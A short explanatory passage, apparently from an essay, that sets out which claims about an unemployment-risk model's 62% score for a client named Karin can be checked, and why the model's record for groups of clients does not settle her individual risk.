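| The model returns 62% for Karin's file | A second run |
| A client's sex alone never changes the decision | A formal proof, if the model is small enough |
| About 62% of clients with this score stay out of work | The outcomes of many such clients a year later |
| Karin's own risk is 62% | No known procedure |

The last claim is about the world, so it doesn't follow from axioms as a theorem does, and her single outcome can't confirm it either.

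Even an unreliable model can also be useful if people can check each output. If a model proves only one theorem in a hundred attempts, mathematicians can run every attempt through Lean and keep the proof that passes. Karin's office can't sort its scores this way, because it can't tell which probabilities are right when it has to decide. It has to rely on the model's record for groups of clients, which may be a year out of date and may not describe her.
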